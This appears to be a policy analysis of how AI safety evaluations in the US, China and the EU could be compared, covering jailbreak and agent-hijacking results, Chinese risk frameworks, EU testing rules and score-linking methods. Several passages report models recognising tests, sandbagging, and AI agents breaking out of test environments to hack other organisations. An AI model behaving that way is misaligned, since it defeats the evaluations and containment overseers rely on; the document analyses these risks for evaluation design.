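Reversing one score wouldn't produce the other, because a neutral answer may satisfy both sides and a refusal may satisfy both content rules. A Chinese pass rate also depends on pornography, privacy and discrimination, which CAISI's political test doesn't cover. A joint test could at least include factual questions with agreed evidence, such as the date of a law or the text of a treaty. For questions of opinion, the two governments could publish the model's answers and each mark them by its own rules. They would disagree about which answers were good,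 but they could check whether the model had given both of them the same answers.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The title of the Chinese standard contains the word 安全 (anquan), which can mean either safety or security. English speakers usually use "safety" for preventing accidents and harmful behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers. The standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the text is mainly about unintended problems. Even within CSET's translation, the rule that companies must separate a model's training environment from the one that serves users appears as "Model Environment Security" in the main text and "Model Environment Safety" in the appendix.

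An anquan score of 95% in a Chinese report could therefore refer to political content, discrimination, leaks of personal data or resistance to hackers. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation reported several of these separately. It counted weakness against jailbreaking and agent hijacking as security problems, and reported agreement with CCP narratives under a different heading. In agent hijacking, hidden instructions lead an agent away from its user's task. An English reader who saw a safety score of 95% for a Chinese model next to CAISI's poor security results might think one of them had to be wrong.

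The Chinese and American results could both be right. DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The Chinese refusal check doesn't require jailbreaking, so a company could ask its model the questions in plain wording. A model that refused 95% of them would meet the Chinese minimum even if it complied almost every time someone used the jailbreaking technique.

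## Chinese tests for dangerous capabilities

TC260, the committee behind China's standard for generative AI, addresses dangerous capabilities in a separate document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It released the framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that AI's growing ability to improve itself could take it beyond human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and its appendices cover risk grading and the management of AI agents.

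TC260's framework sorts risks by whether they arise within the AI itself, in its applications or in its wider effects. As *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes, some frontier AI companies instead classify risks by what models can do and set capability thresholds. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version of the TC260 framework, from 2024, as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. The second version, from 2025, recommended establishing an AI safety assessment system, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie considers the science of measuring AI safety immature both in China and elsewhere.

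Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written their own framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs the OpenCompass platform, and Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework came out in July 2026. It sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safety measures. These lines divide models into three zones. Models in the green zone need only standard measures, and those in the yellow zone need extra safeguards and authorisation. Developers should restrict or suspend models in the red zone. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

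A benchmark score alone doesn't determine a model's zone. In November 2026 Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai published a companion framework for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging four things together: where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three outpace the fourth. Evaluators in countries with different defences could therefore get identical scores for a model and correctly put it in different zones.

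Tse and colleagues also recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw them after release. They say testers can assess a closed model as its developer runs it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but should assess an open-weight model by how capable a well-resourced group could make it through further training (fine-tuning).

This is a sensible way to estimate risk, but it biases a comparison of American and Chinese capability. If a closed American model and an open Chinese one have the same underlying ability, the Chinese model would tend to get the higher score and face the stricter limit. Removing safeguards from only the small models would also distort the comparison. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. To compare ability, testers would have to remove the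 safeguards from every model, or at least test every model without its filters, as CAISI did with American models.

Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing they recommend on how a release compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models above that level, and lighter checks for models well below it. A developer would therefore have to know how far behind its model is, and most measured estimates of that lag range from four to eight months. Z.ai helped write this guidance and would face lighter checks if its models ranked lower, which is a good reason for someone else to make the estimate.

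American companies don't share a common threshold either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that frontier companies have set theirs ad hoc and with little justification, and that the thresholds don't even address the same risks. It proposes a procedure for turning the companies' wording into numerical limits that an auditor could check. Applying the same procedure to the Chinese yellow lines would show whether a model that triggers a warning under them would also trigger one under an American company's thresholds.

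### What the Shanghai laboratory tests

Shanghai AI Lab first applied the framework in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports results in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

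The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al.) covers eight Chinese models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max, and five American ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six of the Chinese models but only one of the American ones had open weights, so the separate rules for open-weight models would mostly affect the Chinese models. The edition has updated tests in five areas, but not in biology or chemistry, so the laboratory's results in those fields date from 2025, several model generations ago.

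Western evaluators test many of the same abilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology, cyber skills and autonomy. The table compares the laboratory's tests with UK AISI's and the American ones.

| Domain | Shanghai AI Laboratory | American and British evaluators | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybench and PACEbench | CAISI has used Cybench, and UK AISI uses tasks from novice to expert level | Cybench is the same benchmark |
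| Biology | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | UK AISI tests open questions, writing protocols and laboratory troubleshooting | Troubleshooting is a common skill |
| Chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals | UK AISI reports chemistry together with biology | Subject matter |
| Loss of control | Deception, deliberate underperformance, self-replication, agents that change their own memory and tools | UK AISI tests long software tasks and skills that could lead to hazardous abilities | Partial |

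Testing the same skill is weaker evidence that scores are comparable than using the same benchmark. UK AISI found that models outperform experts with PhDs at laboratory troubleshooting, but that doesn't show how they would score on Shanghai's protocol questions, which may be easier or harder. The loss-of-control tests differ more, because hour-long software tasks measure a model's ability and deception tests measure its tendency to deceive. A very capable model could do well on the software tasks and never deceive anyone.

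In the laboratory's persuasion test, Liu and colleagues had models try to change the opinions of other AI models. Testers can use exactly the same AI audience every time, which avoids the problem that one country's public may be easier to sway than another's. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. However, an argument that persuades a language model may not persuade a person, and the researchers reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62% by training models to resist manipulation. Because the score depends heavily on how the audience was trained, two laboratories would need the same audience as well as the same topics to compare scores.

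Besides the Shanghai tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite for frontier risks, led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. China is therefore no more likely than the West to have a single risk score.

### Cybench in Shanghai and Washington

Cybench, which the Network's institutes ran in English, offers the best chance of a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues gave its exercises to agents working in an isolated copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. The agents solved easy and medium exercises quickly but consistently failed those that required long-term planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates).

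CAISI's Cybench scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 nearly allow a direct comparison with the Shanghai report, but Liu and colleagues tested closely related models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. They class the latter as a standard model, not a reasoning model. If Kimi scored lower in Shanghai than in Washington, the cause could be the difference between versions rather than how the laboratories ran the test. The easiest way to compare the laboratories would be for both to test the same open-weight model, since they could download the same file. They would also have to allow the same number of attempts at each exercise.

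The token budget may matter less for models of that generation. In the Shanghai tests, agents typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, and did not correct their approach after an error. An agent that repeats its mistakes gains little from more tokens, which fits the Network's finding that doubling the token limit barely helped.

Liu and colleagues use Cybench to estimate uplift, but the agents worked alone. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. A model might fail an exercise by itself and still save a skilled attacker hours of work. It might also solve an exercise that the attacker would have found easy anyway.

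PACEbench is meant to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. Liu and colleagues expanded it to 32 environments, some with defences the model has to get past. The nearest British test is AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps. The matching numbers are a coincidence, and a score of 16 would mean different things on the two tests, because AISI's steps are stages of a single attack and each PACEbench environment is a separate challenge.

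### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI argues that developers' assessments of their own models lack standardisation and independent checks. Having one organisation test every developer's models removes many of the differences in settings that make separate reports hard to compare, though the organisation can still run some models better than others.

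The platform's 2026 results appear in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, less than a month before the August report, so changes to the tests or the formula could account for part of the increase. Running older models through the new version would show whether they did. CAISI did this with DeepSeek R1-0528 when it changed its political test.

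A risk index can also rise severalfold without any increase in ability. Suppose an index multiplies a model's ability score by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with an ability score of 50 that refuses 98% of harmful requests scores 50 × 0.02 = 1. If its successor has the same ability but refuses only 92%, it scores 50 × 0.08 = 4. A government trying to decide whether a rival's models had become more capable would therefore need the ability score by itself.

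### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a June 2026 study by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Its founders used a test developed by Anthropic on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The test presents fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for recognition. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional.

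Recognition distorts a comparison when it changes behaviour and some models do it more often than others. Let r be the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests. Then:

measured rate of bad behaviour = r × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose an American model and a Chinese model both behave badly in 40% of the scenarios they take to be real and in 5% of those they recognise as tests. The American model recognises 80% of the test scenarios, so its measured rate of bad behaviour is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12%. The Chinese model recognises 10%, so its measured rate is 36.5%. It looks three times as dangerous, although the two would behave identically after release. If the next Chinese model recognised 70% of the scenarios, its measured rate would fall to 15.5%, and its developer could report a large safety improvement even though only the recognition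 rate had changed.

Evaluators could compare only the scenarios that neither model recognised. That would give the right answer in this example, but in practice the unrecognised scenarios may be the less dramatic ones, which tempt models less. More realistic scenarios would be a better remedy, but they would have to be equally realistic in each language, because an awkward translation could reveal that a scenario is artificial.

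A model that recognizes a test can also score lower than it is able to. Liu and colleagues include tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. Hacking exercises are obviously tests, so the concern with them is whether the model holds back. If two models could each solve 60% of the exercises but one deliberately failed a third of those it could solve, that model would score 40%. With a yellow line at 50%, only the other model would cross it.

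Recognition is difficult to measure because a model can notice a test without writing that down. Evaluators may also have access to all of an open-weight model's reasoning but only a summary of a closed model's, which would make the closed model seem less aware. Tse and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether a model uses extended reasoning and whether safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final answer. Evaluators who publish recognition rates would need to give the same details for each model.

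## The European Union's requirements for model evaluations

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for how carefully developers test their models but largely leaves the choice of tasks, languages and thresholds to them. China's standard for generative AI, by contrast, specifies how many test questions a company must use and what share of the answers must be acceptable. The Act's strictest rules for model developers cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones on the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

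Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name any. The details are in a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter requires developers to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

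The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. So even if the Safety and Security chapter made its signatories' scores comparable, those scores would not show how American models compare with Chinese ones.

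### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the rules for evaluations. It begins with three qualities, familiar from experimental science, that every evaluation should have. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) draws on fields such as psychology, economics and biology for ways to achieve them.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer can show this by using enough items, keeping them out of the training data, repeating the test with different prompts and reading the transcripts. The US and Singapore found their parsing fault in 2024 by reading transcripts together. These methods are examples, and a developer may use others.

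External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The chapter suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world. For example, a developer that simulated an attack on a company network might report that no human defenders were watching, so a real attack would probably succeed less often.

Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and settings. This makes a developer's result easier to check, but doesn't make it comparable with a rival's, because two reproducible tests may have no tasks in common.

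The appendix requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. Developers have to minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including when the model sandbags. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. But each developer writes its own misuse scenarios, so one that expects a lone amateur can justify a smaller effort than one that expects a well-funded criminal gang.

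Developers must also test whether their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. Their testing teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. Teams should also have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower a model's scores, which would have helped with several of the faults in the Network's exercises.

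Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified testers, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. To count as at least as safe, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

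Saturated benchmarks could make this second exception too easy to use, because a far more capable model might score only negligibly higher on them. The chapter partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a safety margin, and no other reasonable grounds for expecting a material increase in risk. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, so it will usually choose one of its own. The exception therefore does little to help compare rival companies' closed models.

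### Two developers that both comply

The chapter sets no pass mark. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and explains why the risk is acceptable at each. It must include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached.

Suppose developers A and B both test for cyberattack risk. A is worried about criminals who can easily try again after a failure, so it allows five attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. B is worried about intruders whom defenders would lock out after one mistake, so it allows one attempt. Both choices fit the chapter's rule about matching the likely attacker.

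To isolate the effect of these choices, suppose the two models are equally able. Each solves 90% of easy tasks, 30% of medium ones and 2% of hard ones on a single attempt, in both English and French. If attempts are independent, five attempts raise the success rate to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) on medium tasks and to about 10% on hard ones.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, medium and hard tasks | 20, 40 and 20 | 10, 40 and 50 |
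| Language | English | French |
| Attempts per task | Five, any success counts | One |
| Score | 69% | 22% |
| Score at which the developer adds safeguards | 75% | 20% |
| Outcome | No extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

Both developers could document and repeat their tests and defend their thresholds. Yet A's model looks three times as capable as B's, and only B has to add safeguards.

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could explain some of the difference. Developers must give it a report on each model, with the relevant results and a description of the tasks, scoring and elicitation. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If the AI Office had all of A's transcripts, it could count only the first attempts, which would lower A's score to 38%. The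 scoring rule therefore accounts for 31 points of the 47-point gap. The other 16 come from the mix of tasks, but rescaling the totals would not reveal that without information about the tasks' difficulty. The simplest check would be to give both models the same tasks.

Developers make different choices about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' disclosures about elicitation with Appendix 3. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in some weapons tests. A government that saw only the final percentages would not know which of these practices the developer had used.

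### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Gao (2026) goes through the powers article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

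*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any access the developer's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's activity, which would help keep private test questions out of future training data.

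These powers could remove one obstacle to comparing American and Chinese models, which is that CAISI and a Chinese institute would have unequal access to them. The Commission can demand the same access from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It could still have difficulty enforcing its demand against a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

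By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had not publicly reported the results of any evaluation under these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

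The first enforcement cases may concern the safety of testing. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

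The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers these incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may have little control over tests that developers run long before they release a model, although the chapter calls for signatories to assess risks throughout development.

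### The tests that the AI Office has commissioned

The AI Office has worked on joint tests with other governments, including the Network's cybersecurity exercise. It is also paying contractors to develop its own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the budget at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Four lots cover the four risks in the Code of Practice, and a fifth covers broader "sociotechnical" risks. The contractors will propose risk thresholds and build evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to the tender notice (the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

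The research organisation FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which includes standardised reporting procedures (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). One member of its consortium, SecureBio, had already won a contract from CAISI to develop evaluations of biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). Using the same contractor could make the American and European tests more alike, but SecureBio's announcement of the European contract doesn't mention any shared items that could link the two sets of scores.

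The AI Office is also developing a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from developers. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system should help to exclude testers who are weak or have conflicts of interest, but two excellent testers could still choose different tasks.

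The Act also provides for harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Companies that follow them are presumed to comply. Developers can rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard is available. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a finished standard for evaluating these models. The Commission's private tests are therefore the closest thing to a common European benchmark, though it hasn't committed to running them on every model.

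### Tests in the EU's official languages

The EU has 24 official languages, but the Safety and Security chapter doesn't require tests in any of them. The implementing regulation requires companies to write their formal replies to the Commission's preliminary findings in an official language, but this rule doesn't concern models' language abilities.

A developer may have an indirect duty to test its safeguards in several languages. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack in English but only 70% in Maltese. An attacker could get past many refusals with a translation program, and a developer that tested only in English would have missed this easy way to jailbreak the model. But a model that could barely answer a question in Maltese wouldn't breach the chapter, which addresses severe risks and sets no minimum quality of service.

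The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come closer to a duty of that kind. They require training and test data to take account of the place where people will use the system, which could include the language used there. The EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Even then, they won't set a common minimum score for each language.

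Researchers have built multilingual tests, and the Commission's translation department is preparing versions of MMLU, but developers have no legal duty to use any of them. EuroEval, an open-source project, ranks models separately in each language. Its mix of tests varies between languages, so a model's Danish and Italian scores aren't directly comparable, though two models' Danish scores are. EU20 uses the same questions in every language, which makes scores easier to compare between languages despite translation errors, but it leaves out Croatian, Irish and Maltese.

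The Nordic and Baltic study found that translated exams can be poor predictors of local knowledge, so a public authority in Estonia that wants to buy a chatbot would still need questions about Estonian law and services that were originally written in Estonian. The AI Office could use translated tasks to check whether a dangerous skill or a weak safeguard appears in one language but not another.

### Should the EU require a common test?

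Samwald and colleagues call finding the best ways to evaluate these models an "evolving challenge", which is a good reason not to write particular tests into the rules. The chapter dates from July 2025, when its drafters named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models. A test hard enough for those models could easily be saturated by now. The drafters suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, which is too slow to keep a list of benchmarks current.

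A fixed public test would also leak into training data, and developers could tune their models to it. Different models may need different prompts and tools, according to the Network's guide.

The main drawback of leaving the methods open is that neither the Commission nor anyone else can use developers' reports to tell which of two models is more dangerous. A company that chooses both the test and the threshold also has an incentive to pick ones that let it avoid extra safeguards. Outside evaluators and the AI Office can object to a poor choice, but many combinations will be defensible, as with developers A and B. This flexibility is also in tension with Article 55, which calls for "standardised" protocols.

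Saturation and contamination are stronger arguments against a fixed public test than against a common one. The Commission could run a private set of tasks on every model, replace the tasks regularly, and still expect developers to do their own testing. Developers and other governments would then have trouble checking the questions and how answers were marked, as with CAISI's PortBench.

The elicitation problem would be harder to solve. The AI Office would need developers' advice to get the best performance out of unfamiliar models, and a developer that gave good advice could get a higher danger score and stricter obligations than one that gave little. The Commission can demand access to a model, but it can't easily tell whether a developer has shared its best prompts.

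## How school exams are put on one scale, and what AI tests would need

If the Commission ran the same private tasks on every model, it could compare the scores directly. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept each other's tests, so comparing their results would mean converting scores from one test to the scale of another. School testers have long experience of this, and the closest precedent is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. The OECD says more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025.

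### How PISA matches its versions

PISA begins with a framework for each subject. Each framework defines proficiency in the subject and the kinds of task that can measure it, according to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*. The participating countries therefore know what the test is meant to measure before anyone argues about particular items.

The OECD supplies source versions in English and French so that two people in each country can translate the test independently. A third person reconciles the two translations. Expert verifiers whose mother tongue is the language of instruction then check the result against one or both source versions (OECD). Two translators rarely make the same slip, so comparing their translations would probably reveal an error like the missing "not" in the German version of MGSM. Using two source languages also helps to expose phrases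 that only work in English.

Experts in each country also review the items. According to the OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, national mathematics experts reviewed the full set for PISA 2022. Researchers can use their ratings to check whether a country would have done better on the items its own experts preferred.

No student takes the whole PISA test. The basic design groups items into small clusters and spreads them over many test forms, so that each cluster appears equally often and in every position. In 2022 the reading and mathematics tests were also adaptive, so a student's earlier answers affected which items came next (OECD, *PISA 2022 Technical Report*, 2023). Because the forms overlap, statisticians can place students on one scale even when they answered different items.

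They do this with item response theory. They estimate one set of parameters for each item using data from all countries, then check how well those parameters fit each combination of country and language. In recent cycles, the limit for misfit has been 0.12, which roughly means that actual success rates differ from predicted rates by 12 percentage points on average. If an item exceeds the limit in one group, PISA gives that group its own parameters for the item.

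For example, suppose students of average ability get an item right 60% of the time in most countries but only 40% when they take it in Finnish. With the common parameters, the item would lower Finland's average. With its own parameters for Finnish, the statistical model predicts a 40% success rate for these students, so the item no longer counts against Finland but still helps to distinguish stronger Finnish students from weaker ones. This correction is right if the translation made the item harder, but if Finnish schools teach the topic badly, it removes a real weakness from the score. The item also stops linking Finland to other countries, so a group that needs its own parameters for 10 of 40 items is linked to the others by only 30.

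A different choice of common items would have produced a slightly different link. Linking error is the uncertainty that comes from this. For reading, the OECD put it at 3.93 points between 2015 and 2018, on a scale where one standard deviation was originally 100 points. Suppose a country's average has a standard error of 3 points in each year. The standard error of the change is then

√(3² + 3² + 3.93²) ≈ 5.8

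and the 95% margin is about 11 points. Without the linking error it would be about 8 points, and a fall of 10 points would wrongly count as significant. Testing more students would reduce the first two terms but not the third.

### Disputes and failures

In 2014, the Danish statisticians Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen published a reanalysis of PISA's 2006 reading results. At that time, PISA used a simpler model that generally assumed an item was equally hard for students of the same ability in every country. They found that the model fitted the data badly and that the rankings depended so heavily on the choice of items that Denmark could have come anywhere from 5th to 37th. From 2015, PISA used a more flexible model and allowed many more exceptions for individual countries.

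The newer methods have critics too. In *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke re-examine how PISA measures the uncertainty in countries' trends. But *Theoretical considerations on scaling methodology in PISA*, a mathematical review from the OECD, supports the robustness of the scale. Outsiders can follow this argument because the OECD publishes its data and methods.

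Student behaviour and low school participation can undermine comparisons even when the statistical methods are sound. The OECD withheld Spain's 2018 reading results for several months because some students had rushed through a section of easy questions and given implausible answers. In 2025 too few American schools responded fully. The OECD published the US results but warned that it could not rule out bias or determine its direction (Chalkbeat, 2026). Only Albania's results had a similar warning.

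PISA has an adjudication group that reviews evidence of such problems and recommends what to do about them. The OECD's *Reader's Guide* says that a few participants did not meet the technical standards in 2025. The OECD also states the limits of particular comparisons. For example, its *PISA 2025 Insights and Interpretations* (2026) leaves Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Spain out of the average change in science scores since 2022. The Network has no public equivalent of this group, so nobody has the job of withholding a laboratory's score or attaching a warning to it.

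### Equating and weaker links

PISA's translations are versions of a single test. Converting scores between an American test and a Chinese one is harder. The US Army faced an early form of this problem in the First World War, when it made several versions of its Army Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating. Testing specialists set strict conditions for such conversions and use "equating" only for those that make scores fully interchangeable. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists six requirements. The right-hand column of the table gives cases where AI scores would fail them.

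| Requirement | Meaning | How AI scores can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | C-Eval covers Chinese law and MMLU covers American law |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, aids and scoring match | Laboratories set different token limits |
| Equal, high reliability | Both tests are precise, and equally so | One mathematics test has 30 problems and another has 1,319 |
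| Equity | At any given ability, a test-taker has no reason to prefer one test | A model that writes long answers does better with human markers than with exact matching |
| Same conversion for every group | It doesn't matter whose results the statistician uses to estimate it | Models have an advantage on their own country's exam |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original | A regression predicts a Swedish exam score from translated MMLU |

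Moses describes the requirements as aspirations that real tests rarely meet in full. The symmetry requirement rules out using ordinary prediction to put two tests on a common scale. Suppose both tests have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction for someone who scores 70 on the first test is 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 on the second. But the best prediction for someone who scores 66 on the second is 62.8 on the first, not 70. Such predictions are still useful for estimating a missing score.

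A concordance is a table that matches scores on two similar but different tests and can be read in either direction. American universities use one for the SAT and the ACT, the two main admissions tests. The table depends on who took the tests. In one version, mathematics made up half of the SAT total but a quarter of the ACT total, which largely explains why the concordance differed between men and women. A concordance between national AI suites that give different weights to cyber or mathematics would likewise depend on which models were tested.

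Vertical scaling puts tests of increasing difficulty, such as exams for successive school years, on one scale. Measured growth then depends on the statistical method as well as on the students. Moses cites a description of these scales as a "ruler that bends". AI researchers face a similar task when they put a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale, because any test hard enough for the 2026 model would have been nearly impossible for the 2023 one.

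### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt at such a scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, linking them through models tested on several of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded that paper and some DeepMind researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

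Suppose an old model, P, scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model, Q, scores 88% on it and 27% on a hard benchmark, on which the newest model, R, scores 73%. P and R have no benchmark in common. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, 50% is 0, 88% is about 2, 27% is about −1 and 73% is about 1. Q is therefore about 2 units above P on the easy benchmark, and R is about 2 units above Q on the hard one, so R is about 4 units above P. If Q's training data had included the answers to the easy benchmark, the estimated distance between P and R would be wrong, even if the training data for P and R had included no benchmark answers.

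The index uses the same kind of curve as CAISI's scale but gives each benchmark its own slope, so some benchmarks can separate models more sharply than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

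Claude Fable 5.2 set a record index score of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks drawn from the organisation's work. An index score therefore compares a model with other models, and a government would need separate evidence about what the model can do in a job.

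Epoch AI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 149.2, just below GPT-5, and CAISI also judged it to be at about GPT-5's level. This agreement is encouraging for the method, although the two results aren't fully independent because some of the benchmarks overlap. The scores of three models rated on both scales also show how hard it would be to convert one scale to the other.

| Model | CAISI | Epoch AI, with 90% interval |
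|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |

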